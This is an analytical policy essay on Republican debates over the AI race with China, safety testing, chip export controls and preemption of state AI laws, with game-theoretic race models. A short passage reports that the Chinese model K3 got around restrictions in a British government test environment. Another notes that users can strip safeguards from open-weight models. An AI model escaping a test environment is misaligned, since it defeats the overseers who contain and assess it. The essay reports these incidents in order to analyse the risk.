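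But an essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything, and Chinese leaders also want to develop AI quickly. In July Xi Jinping compared AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that without reins AI could become a wild horse beyond human control. Xi's position is fairly similar to Cruz's, since both men accept that the danger may be real and neither wants to stop AI development.

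These documents do not limit how large a model a Chinese company may train, so the premise that China will not slow down is correct as a description of what China is doing now. But the race argument depends on a stronger claim, that China would continue even if the United States slowed down, and nobody has tested that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the stronger claim as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) On this view, the United States can win by racing if China slows, and must race to avoid losing if China doesn't. They reject this picture because racing also raises each side's own risk of disaster and makes the other side more likely to race. On September 13 China's minister of state security wrote that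 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was calling for better security rather than a faster race, but a government that feels threatened by its rival's models has an obvious reason to want equally good ones.

American restraint might not reassure Beijing either. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

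### What a test would cost and what a halt would cost

Many Republicans use the race argument against regulation in general, but proposals differ widely in how much they would delay American AI development. The table below starts from Epoch AI's estimate of an average US lead of seven months. It also assumes that China's speed would not change, which favors the race argument.

| Measure | Development time lost | American lead afterwards |
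|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing without waiting for results, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Almost none | About 7 months |
| Compulsory 90-day test before release | None if the company keeps working on its next model; 3 months if it stops | 4 to 7 months |
| One-year halt | 12 months | None; China leads by 5 months |
| Two-year halt | 24 months | None; China leads by 17 months |

The 90 days come from the voluntary order that Trump declined to sign in May. A company that delays a release loses sales and may lose some customers to a Chinese rival. But its engineers keep their knowledge and can use the unreleased model in their own research while the government tests it. The premise that rules would slow the United States is therefore true of a halt, but a test before release would barely slow it.

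Opponents can answer that testing requirements usually grow. A government office with too few experts might develop a backlog, and under Hawley's bill the Secretary of Energy would later recommend licensing requirements. This worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for setting the testers a deadline, or for voting against licensing when someone proposes it, than for refusing to test the models at all. China issued its guidelines on agents in May, and Moonshot released K3 in July. The guidelines evidently did not cripple Chinese developers, though two months is too short to prove much and guidelines are weaker than a law.

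### Decisive power and the "two races"

American companies have had the best models on Epoch AI's index since 2023, but this has not given the United States decisive power over China. So far, leads of a few months have meant better products and hacking tools. They could matter much more if AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, because a country slightly ahead might then improve its models faster than its rival and widen its lead. The claim about decisive power is a forecast about superintelligence or something close to it.

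The claim about values works better for today's systems. Beijing wants to shape the values of AI. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a companion piece on the journal's website, 求是网, proposes doing this with the "common values of all humanity", one of Xi's slogans. For chatbots, then, Cruz's concern is justified. But nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence chosen values. Developers can therefore influence AI's values now, when leading is not decisive, but may lose that ability by the time leading becomes decisive.

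Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who works on AI policy, made a similar distinction in testimony to a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. "We’re not in one AI race with China – we’re in two," he said. One race is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and Beall wanted America to dominate it through "deregulation and acceleration". The other is toward superintelligence. He described it as a contest between humanity and its own creation that "cannot be won – only survived".

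Beall recommended that the United States protect its technology from theft by the Chinese military, promote its use at home and abroad, and prepare for superintelligence, possibly through a treaty. His testimony shows that a person can be as hawkish about China as Cruz and still reject the race argument for superintelligence. But the same companies compete in both the commercial race and the race to superintelligence, with the same chips and often the same models. Accelerating the commercial race therefore also brings superintelligence closer, and Beall did not explain how to distinguish the two races.

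Who owns an AI system matters a great deal if the danger is misuse, but not at all if people lose control of the system and it kills everyone. In cases in between, such as a runaway system that does great damage before someone stops it, it would help if the company's engineers and computers were within reach of your own government.

Owning the leading model also protects a country less when anyone can download a model. Moonshot published K3's weights, and McGuire noted that users can fairly easily remove the safeguards from such models. A terrorist group with enough computing power could run a modified copy no matter which country was ahead.

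Chinese systems can also escape their makers' control. In August, K3 got around restrictions in a British government test environment. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites such incidents to argue that the United States and China should both slow down, and that their companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing safety information. An American lead protects against a Chinese accident only if the United States uses it to build defenses or to persuade China to take more care.

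### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk from rushing depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. The probabilities in this example are invented and only illustrate the comparison.

Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and slowing down a 15% chance. Suppose also that slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 60%. Slowing then removes 5 percentage points of catastrophe and adds 40 points of Chinese lead. If *b* is how bad a Chinese lead is compared with the catastrophe, slowing is better only when

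0.40 × *b* < 0.05, so *b* < 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125.

In other words, slowing is better only if a Chinese lead is less than 12.5% as bad as the catastrophe. Someone for whom *b* is exactly 12.5% would be indifferent between a certain Chinese lead and a one-in-eight chance of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would accept the Chinese lead to avoid that risk, so on these numbers they should favor slowing down. If it is a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, many would take the one-in-eight chance.

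The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Changed assumption | Slowing is better if a Chinese lead is less than |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% as bad as the catastrophe |
| A Chinese lead carries its own 10% chance of catastrophe | About 2.8% as bad, apart from that risk |
| A Chinese lead carries its own 20% chance of catastrophe | Slowing is never better |
| Chinese systems add 10 points of risk whether they lead or follow | 12.5% as bad |
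| A testing rule cuts the risk only from 20% to 19% and raises the chance of a Chinese lead only from 20% to 22% | 50% as bad |
| Both countries slow down: the risk falls to 10%, and the chance of a Chinese lead rises only to 30% | 100% as bad |

If a Chinese lead carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 22% with racing (20% plus a tenth of 20%) and 21% with slowing (15% plus a tenth of 60%). Slowing then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead without catastrophe by 36 points, so the break-even ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8%. If a Chinese lead carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, the totals are 24% with racing and 27% with slowing, so slowing makes catastrophe more likely. This is a better argument for Cruz than the one about values, because it applies even to someone who cares only about human survival.

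However, this argument works only if Chinese systems are more dangerous when they lead than when they follow. A system can escape its makers without being the best in the world, and K3 was well behind its rivals when it got out of the British test environment. If a Chinese company will reach the dangerous level anyway, a few months after an American one, the risk is similar in both cases and the threshold returns to 12.5%. Evidence that the leading country can make the next company's systems safer, for example by sharing what it has learned, would favor racing.

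The testing rule does well in this table because it reduces the lead so little. Someone could accept Cruz's whole view of China, reject a halt, and still support testing.

### A mathematical model of the race

Why would anyone in a race take less care than they think wise? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offered a simple model of competing teams that all want to build the first powerful AI:

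1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions count.
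5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Hostility plays the same role here as *b* in the worked example. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

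Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, full hostility and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is also one half. More teams or more hostility lower the safety level.

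When all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the best team's lead over the next one, Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is its hostility toward the leader. The two options are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a rival with hostility 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the lead doubles or the hostility halves, the level rises to 0.8.

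This result formally supports the Republican view that a lead improves safety. It equally supports the case for better relations with China, because lower hostility has the same effect as a longer lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that knowledge can increase the danger. With two teams and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full hostility (*e* = 1) | Half hostility (*e* = 0.5) |
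|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more to gain from cutting corners on safety than a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals'. At low μ and low hostility, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, though this is not always so. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either. On this view, public rankings that put China a few months behind might encourage recklessness.

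Later researchers have criticized this model because each team chooses only once and cannot respond if a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance step by step until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm advances. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too.

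If each firm sees the other's decision at once and trusts it to act rationally, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, they may never stop. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to keep going no matter what, they race until the disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. It is compatible with the earlier model because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier model, a team can become reckless when it knows how good a rival's AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's, stopping is safer for a team that knows its rival has really stopped. Transparency can still do harm in their model, since a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first.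 The model also assumes that stopping is final, which is unrealistic for governments because they can restart a program at any time.

Real people may not calculate as either model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended partly on their appetite for risk, but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and how much they feared falling behind. Participants in an experiment are not governments, but politicians who constantly hear that China is about to overtake their country might react similarly.

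In that experiment, an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. The same is true of the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), though it improves on Armstrong and colleagues by spreading development over many rounds and examining when unsafe behavior becomes likely in short and long races. Private risk is a poor stand-in for extinction because people have even less reason to be careful when part of the harm falls on others.

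The race also extends beyond the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If any one of them can cause the disaster, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Most of those programs had far less computing power than the American leaders, so the number that could cause it is probably far smaller than 72, but it is more than two.

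### A verified agreement, or a lead spent on safety

In the worked example, slowing down helps most when both countries do it, so the argument depends heavily on whether China would keep an agreement. The case for seeking one begins with the fact that both countries would lose everything if a superintelligence escaped control, whoever had built it. Cheating on a treaty about misuse gains a country a weapon, but if the treaty is about loss of control, the cheater also endangers itself. Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control more openly than Trump has.

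Verification also looks more feasible than people often assume. The largest training runs need enormous buildings full of chips, which give off a lot of heat. Cottier and Bye used public sources and commercial satellite images, and could tell from one picture that the fans on some cooling towers were turning. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect more, and on-site inspectors more still. Beall, a critic of Beijing, told Congress that with appropriate verification "maybe there could be a deal".

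There are strong reasons to doubt that a limit could be enforced. The upper end of Cottier and Bye's estimate is about four times the lower end, and satellite images can't show what the chips are computing. A data center that serves chatbot customers looks much like one that trains a forbidden model. Moonshot allegedly used banned chips in Thailand, which suggests how a company might evade a limit that applied only at home. Because the average gap is seven months, a country that cheated for less than a year could take the lead before anybody proved it had cheated. Dario Amodei, who would prefer that everyone slow down, said in January 2026 that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

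Beijing has not offered such an agreement either. In *Qiushi*, 青原 blames the loss of trust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive "small circles", and admits that cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment is hard to advance. 求是网 therefore proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these is worthwhile, but it would not limit anyone's frontier models. China might also ask the United States to lift its export controls in return for restraint. If the United States agreed, it would give up the advantage in chips that allows it to pause without losing its lead.

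A more modest first step would be common technical safety standards, which Chinese academics proposed in China Daily, with civil aviation as their example. The two governments could also tell each other about accidents. These measures wouldn't slow the race much. They also require little trust, because a country loses little if the other side breaks its word.

The best reply from supporters of the race is that the United States can gain time without trusting China. It can first extend its lead and then use it to work on safety, as Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests. Amodei's plan rests on the same idea. If Parekh's newer figure of nine months is right, restrictions on chips and distillation have already lengthened the lead without American companies having to hurry.

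Nine months is still less than the year or two Amodei wanted, and gaining a lead by building faster also brings dangerous systems sooner. At some point, a government following this strategy has to decide that its lead is long enough, then accept that it will shrink. Politicians who have called every loss of ground to China a disaster would find that very hard. Trump's condition in November was that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. Taken literally, this would let him give up the whole lead and fall slightly behind, although he probably did not mean it that way.

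## Chip exports and Chinese models: a different division over China

Nearly every Republican in this debate agrees that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether American companies should sell China chips that would help it catch up. Republicans who disagree about extinction sometimes agree about chips. Trump and Cruz differ on whether AI could destroy humanity, yet both defended Nvidia in December 2026. Many other Republicans wanted to stop China from getting the chips, mostly because they feared its military.

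### Why chips matter and how licensing works

Developers need AI chips to train a model and to run it for users. More chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more customers. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the chipmaking machines. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who called China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States.

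A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau sets the performance thresholds that determine which chips need a license, and decides how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale and may attach conditions, such as checks on the customer's identity. Companies can design chips that fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with its H20.

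The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch, but it can take some of that control back by passing a law.

### What the administration allowed

Khawam recounts the decisions up to January 2026. Nash (2026) adds the November restrictions in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

| Date | Decision | Terms |
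|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20 | No sales to China |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the ban | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | Approval in principle of Nvidia's much more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X | A 25% tariff for the US Treasury |
| January 2026 | Formal rule for both chips | Case-by-case review; shipments of each chip capped at 50% of its US sales; exporters must certify that buyers screen their own customers |
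| November 2026 | Restrictions on seven Asian companies | Imposed as investigators looked into unlawful rerouting of chips |

The 50% cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so China's new supply for the year could have tripled. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as the older H100, though it has more memory. By that measure, 900,000 H200s would have about 11 times the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated for Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers.

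China bought far less than that. Its government told companies not to buy the H20, then had them pause their H200 orders, and later approved some purchases on condition that the companies also buy Chinese chips. Nash cites documents showing that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies, but the approved chips were not necessarily delivered.

By December 2026, US export rules still allowed H200 sales to China case by case but barred sales of Blackwell, the next generation of chips. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

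### The case for selling

David Sacks argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if a ban pushes China to develop its own. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon more customers, and the revenue pays for better Chinese chips. Selling American chips to China instead helps pay for American research and lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Huang (2026) told the senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology.

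This argument has some merit, since engineers who have built their software around Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. But the Chinese government evidently knows the danger of dependence and is guarding against it. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

China's shortage of chips is a bigger problem for Sacks's argument. As long as Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, Huawei can sell nearly everything it produces whether or not Nvidia sells in China. American chips then mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Chinese chips. The argument would be stronger if Huawei could meet the demand alone.

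### The case against selling

Republican opponents say that chip sales to China shorten the lead both sides want to protect. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a lack of computing power. Selling chips to China would ease that shortage and help it catch up.

They also doubt that the license conditions work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that buyers can redirect chips once inside China. Likely customers also have ties to the Chinese military. The Defense Department, for example, lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the only sensible policy was to ban all exports of AI chips to China.

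A scandal in November 2026 helped the opponents. Jensen Huang confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud computing company Megaspeed, whom US officials accused of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned, returned 11 days later, and testified that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. More importantly for export policy, he admitted to Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's Republican chair, that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). If smugglers can evade an outright ban, conditions on what licensed buyers do with their chips are probably even harder to enforce.

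Tim Scott opened the hearing by warning that losing the AI race "is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He complained that Chinese developers were also using American chips remotely, in data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Trump and Cruz use the same language about the race, but Scott concluded that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

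### The Republican bills

The GAIN AI Act of 2025, by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before foreign ones. It did not directly restrict sales to China, as Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) noted, though a shortage at home could have left few chips to export. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defense bill. Sacks urged senators to remove it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

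Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill. Huang now said one of his principles was that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which is roughly what GAIN AI would have required.

Three more bills, all with Republican and Democratic supporters, advanced in Congress in 2026. American Compass, a conservative think tank, lists the committee votes. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 as the administration moved to approve H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Banks sponsors the Senate version. The Chip Security Act aims to catch smugglers. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, because a ban on American chips matters less if China can buy the machines to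 make its own.

| Bill | House Foreign Affairs Committee vote | What it would do in the version meant for the final defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2, January 21 | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict remote use by Chinese companies |
| Chip Security Act | 42–0, March 26 | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips abroad |
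| MATCH Act | 36–8, April 22 | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar controls |

The 30-day window is weaker than the bill's flat ban on Blackwell chips. It copies a procedure for major arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale. None ultimately stopped one, mostly because a president can veto the resolution. Notice can still help, since officials may negotiate with Congress to avoid a public fight.

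Republicans described that ban in opposite ways. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, presents it as support for Trump's policy. When a social media post called Mast's bill an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Both had a point, because the ban matches Trump's existing policy on Blackwell but would stop him from changing his mind, as he did about the H20.

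### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy each year. The House and Senate write separate versions and then negotiate a final text. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only passed committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Senate leaders put the three chip bills in the manager's amendment to the NDAA, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill prepare for the floor. On July 14, Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion, but the same day Democrats voted against starting debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the Iran war. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Banks's website, adds that the Senate text cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months.

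The House version apparently lacked the three bills. In late August, American Compass and two other conservative groups asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to accept them in the final text. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the technology industry opposed the bills.

The MATCH provisions in the Senate package were stronger than the bill the House committee had approved, but negotiators then softened them. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, whereas the softened version would require it to get American permission.

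On December 3, shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal, who relays a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg expected the text within days. On December 5, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, and called his own bill "SI Overwatch", apparently to match the administration's new name for AI.

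Trump could veto the NDAA, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president needs the bill for military spending and the Iran war. The White House did not comment on the chip measures when Reuters asked in November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

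Banks also claimed public support, citing the Reagan National Defense Survey to say that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. But on that question, 57% favored strict limits and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). His figure is closer to the 64% who wanted chip trade policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage over letting American companies sell abroad.

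### Where Cruz stands

Cruz has defended Nvidia but has not made his position on the chip bills clear. In podcast remarks he posted on December 4, the day after the hearing, he said, "You are not a China hawk if you're taking a chainsaw to NVIDIA." He said the country would lose the AI race without the company, accused Democrats of wanting to wreck the economy, and asked why Republicans were going along with it (*You are not a China hawk*, 2026).

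Cruz did not mention GAIN AI, the Chip Security Act, MATCH or AI OVERWATCH in those remarks, and he was not among AI OVERWATCH's original cosponsors in the Senate. The committee votes in the table were all in the House, and GAIN AI passed the Senate inside a defense bill with many unrelated provisions, so none of these votes shows where he stood on chips.

Cruz's remarks may have been about the attacks on Huang more than about any bill. Political Wire's *Ted Cruz Defends Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying "crippling Nvidia is not standing up to China". That would be a weak objection to AI OVERWATCH, because the bill bans Blackwell sales that the administration already forbids, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

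### Chinese models in American companies

American companies also use Chinese AI, more often by downloading it for free than by buying it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool.

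The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers doesn't have to send data to China, and Beijing can't switch the model off. But the model may have hidden flaws that its users never find, and the company depends on a Chinese developer for the next version. The recommendations seem proportionate to these risks because they cover the most sensitive uses and would leave most private companies free to choose.

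Promoting American open models also has a drawback, since Chinese developers can download them as easily as anyone else. The chairs would give away some American technology to keep users from depending on China's, a trade-off similar to the one Sacks proposed for chips.

### Does either side apply the race argument consistently?

Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by winning. Selling chips to China can be part of the strategy if winning means that most of the world uses American technology, but those sales help China if winning means having better AI than it does. Tim Scott rejected the first meaning when he said the race "is not simply about market share".

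The administration uses both meanings. In May 2026, to protect the American lead, Trump called off the order on voluntary testing, though the order would barely have slowed American developers. In January, his Commerce Department had published the H200 rule, and sales on the scale it allowed could have helped Chinese developers a good deal. On December 4, Trump called the chip "the most powerful weapon in the world", which makes it harder to explain why he let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

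Cruz's argument against a shutdown depends on the second meaning, so by his own reasoning he should worry about large sales of advanced chips to China. He could support strict export controls and still want to protect Nvidia, but he would need to say which sales he would allow.

Opponents of chip sales are more consistent about exports. Their bills would cost American companies some revenue but would probably slow China more than the United States. However, if the controls work, they lengthen the American lead and make safety testing at home less risky. A senator who votes for the controls and then rejects a testing requirement because of China would have to explain why even the longer lead leaves no time for testing.

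## Overriding state AI laws: the policy the race argument was most used to support

Trump and Cruz also used the race with China to argue against state AI laws, which they said would slow American companies down. In 2025 Republican leaders tried twice to pass a ban on such laws in Congress, and when both attempts failed, Trump issued an executive order. Many Republicans resisted, but they talked about children, musicians and the rights of their own states, and few mentioned extinction.

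### What preemption is and why China comes into it

*Preemption* means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and let states go further. It can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or ban state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. A president can't do any of this alone, and federal agencies can do it only with powers Congress has given them.

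Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the usual case for overriding state AI laws. It describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder for companies, especially start-ups.

By mid-2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed major laws on the safety of frontier models, so talk of fifty sets of state rules exaggerates the problem. The three laws also have a lot in common. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours will usually satisfy both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, found that the laws differ in key definitions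 and in whom they cover. Those differences create more work for lawyers, but the expense is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on development. The laws mostly don't apply to start-ups. California's heaviest duties, for instance, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A better argument for preemption is that one state's law can affect people in other states. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California effectively applies in Texas too, where nobody voted for the people who wrote it. Someone who finds this unfair can want a single national law even if there is no race with China.

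### The state-law moratorium of 2025

The first attempt was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package that the House passed by one vote on May 22, 2025. The House text would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

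Republican leaders were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Cruz turned it into a condition for receiving federal money. His first version required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a $42 billion broadband program. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what the procedure allows, objected, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new funding. Democrats argued that the wording still put the $42 billion at risk.

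Cruz defended the provision in an interview on Saturday, June 28, which The Daily BS, a conservative site, republished from the Daily Caller News Foundation. He said that if America lost the race, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position for the next generation", and that any Republican who voted to remove the provision would be giving China "a massive gift". He repeated his comparison between American and European internet policy. He also complained about progressive ideology, saying that Colorado's law on discrimination by AI "turns AI into the left’s DEI police", meaning it would enforce diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

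Marsha Blackburn led the Republican opposition in the Senate. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from unauthorized imitations of their voices. She argued that Congress had proved unable to pass laws that protect people online, so it should not stop states from doing so. Cruz answered that the ELVIS Act was a law of general applicability and would survive. He was probably right about most of the act, but a court might have treated one part differently because it targets software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person.

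Other Republicans objected on principle. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said afterward that she hadn't known the provision was in it and could not "imagine destroying federalism" for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the provision, as 40 state attorneys general from both parties had already done. Speaker Mike Johnson defended the provision, arguing that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would harm national security.

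Blackburn had suggested a two-year pause, which Cruz rejected. On Sunday, June 29, they agreed on five years instead of ten, with exemptions for state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge nearly any law in court, and Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening. Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

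The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Three days earlier, Cruz had expected to win, but once the compromise collapsed he no longer had the votes, and he himself voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

Cruz had said that removing it would "essentially" surrender the AI race to China. Sixteen months later, no federal law had overridden the states, and estimates of the American lead ranged from about six to nine months. The lead might have grown faster without state laws, and the frontier safety laws were still new. None of the three existed when Cruz made his prediction, and California's took effect only in January 2026. But state laws evidently had not ended the American lead. Those Cruz wanted to block mostly covered things like hiring decisions and fake images, which have little to do with how quickly Anthropic or OpenAI can train a model.

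### The defense bill and Trump's order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republicans were again looking for a way to override state laws. They hoped to include the override in the annual defense bill. Trump publicly supported this, writing that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard.

The attempt to block state AI laws through the defense bill failed within weeks. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which credited the defeat to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions. John Thune called the measure controversial and said that "both sides are kind of dug in".

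Trump signed his executive order on December 11. Since he could not override state laws himself, he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

1. The attorney general creates an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026.
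3. States on that list lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
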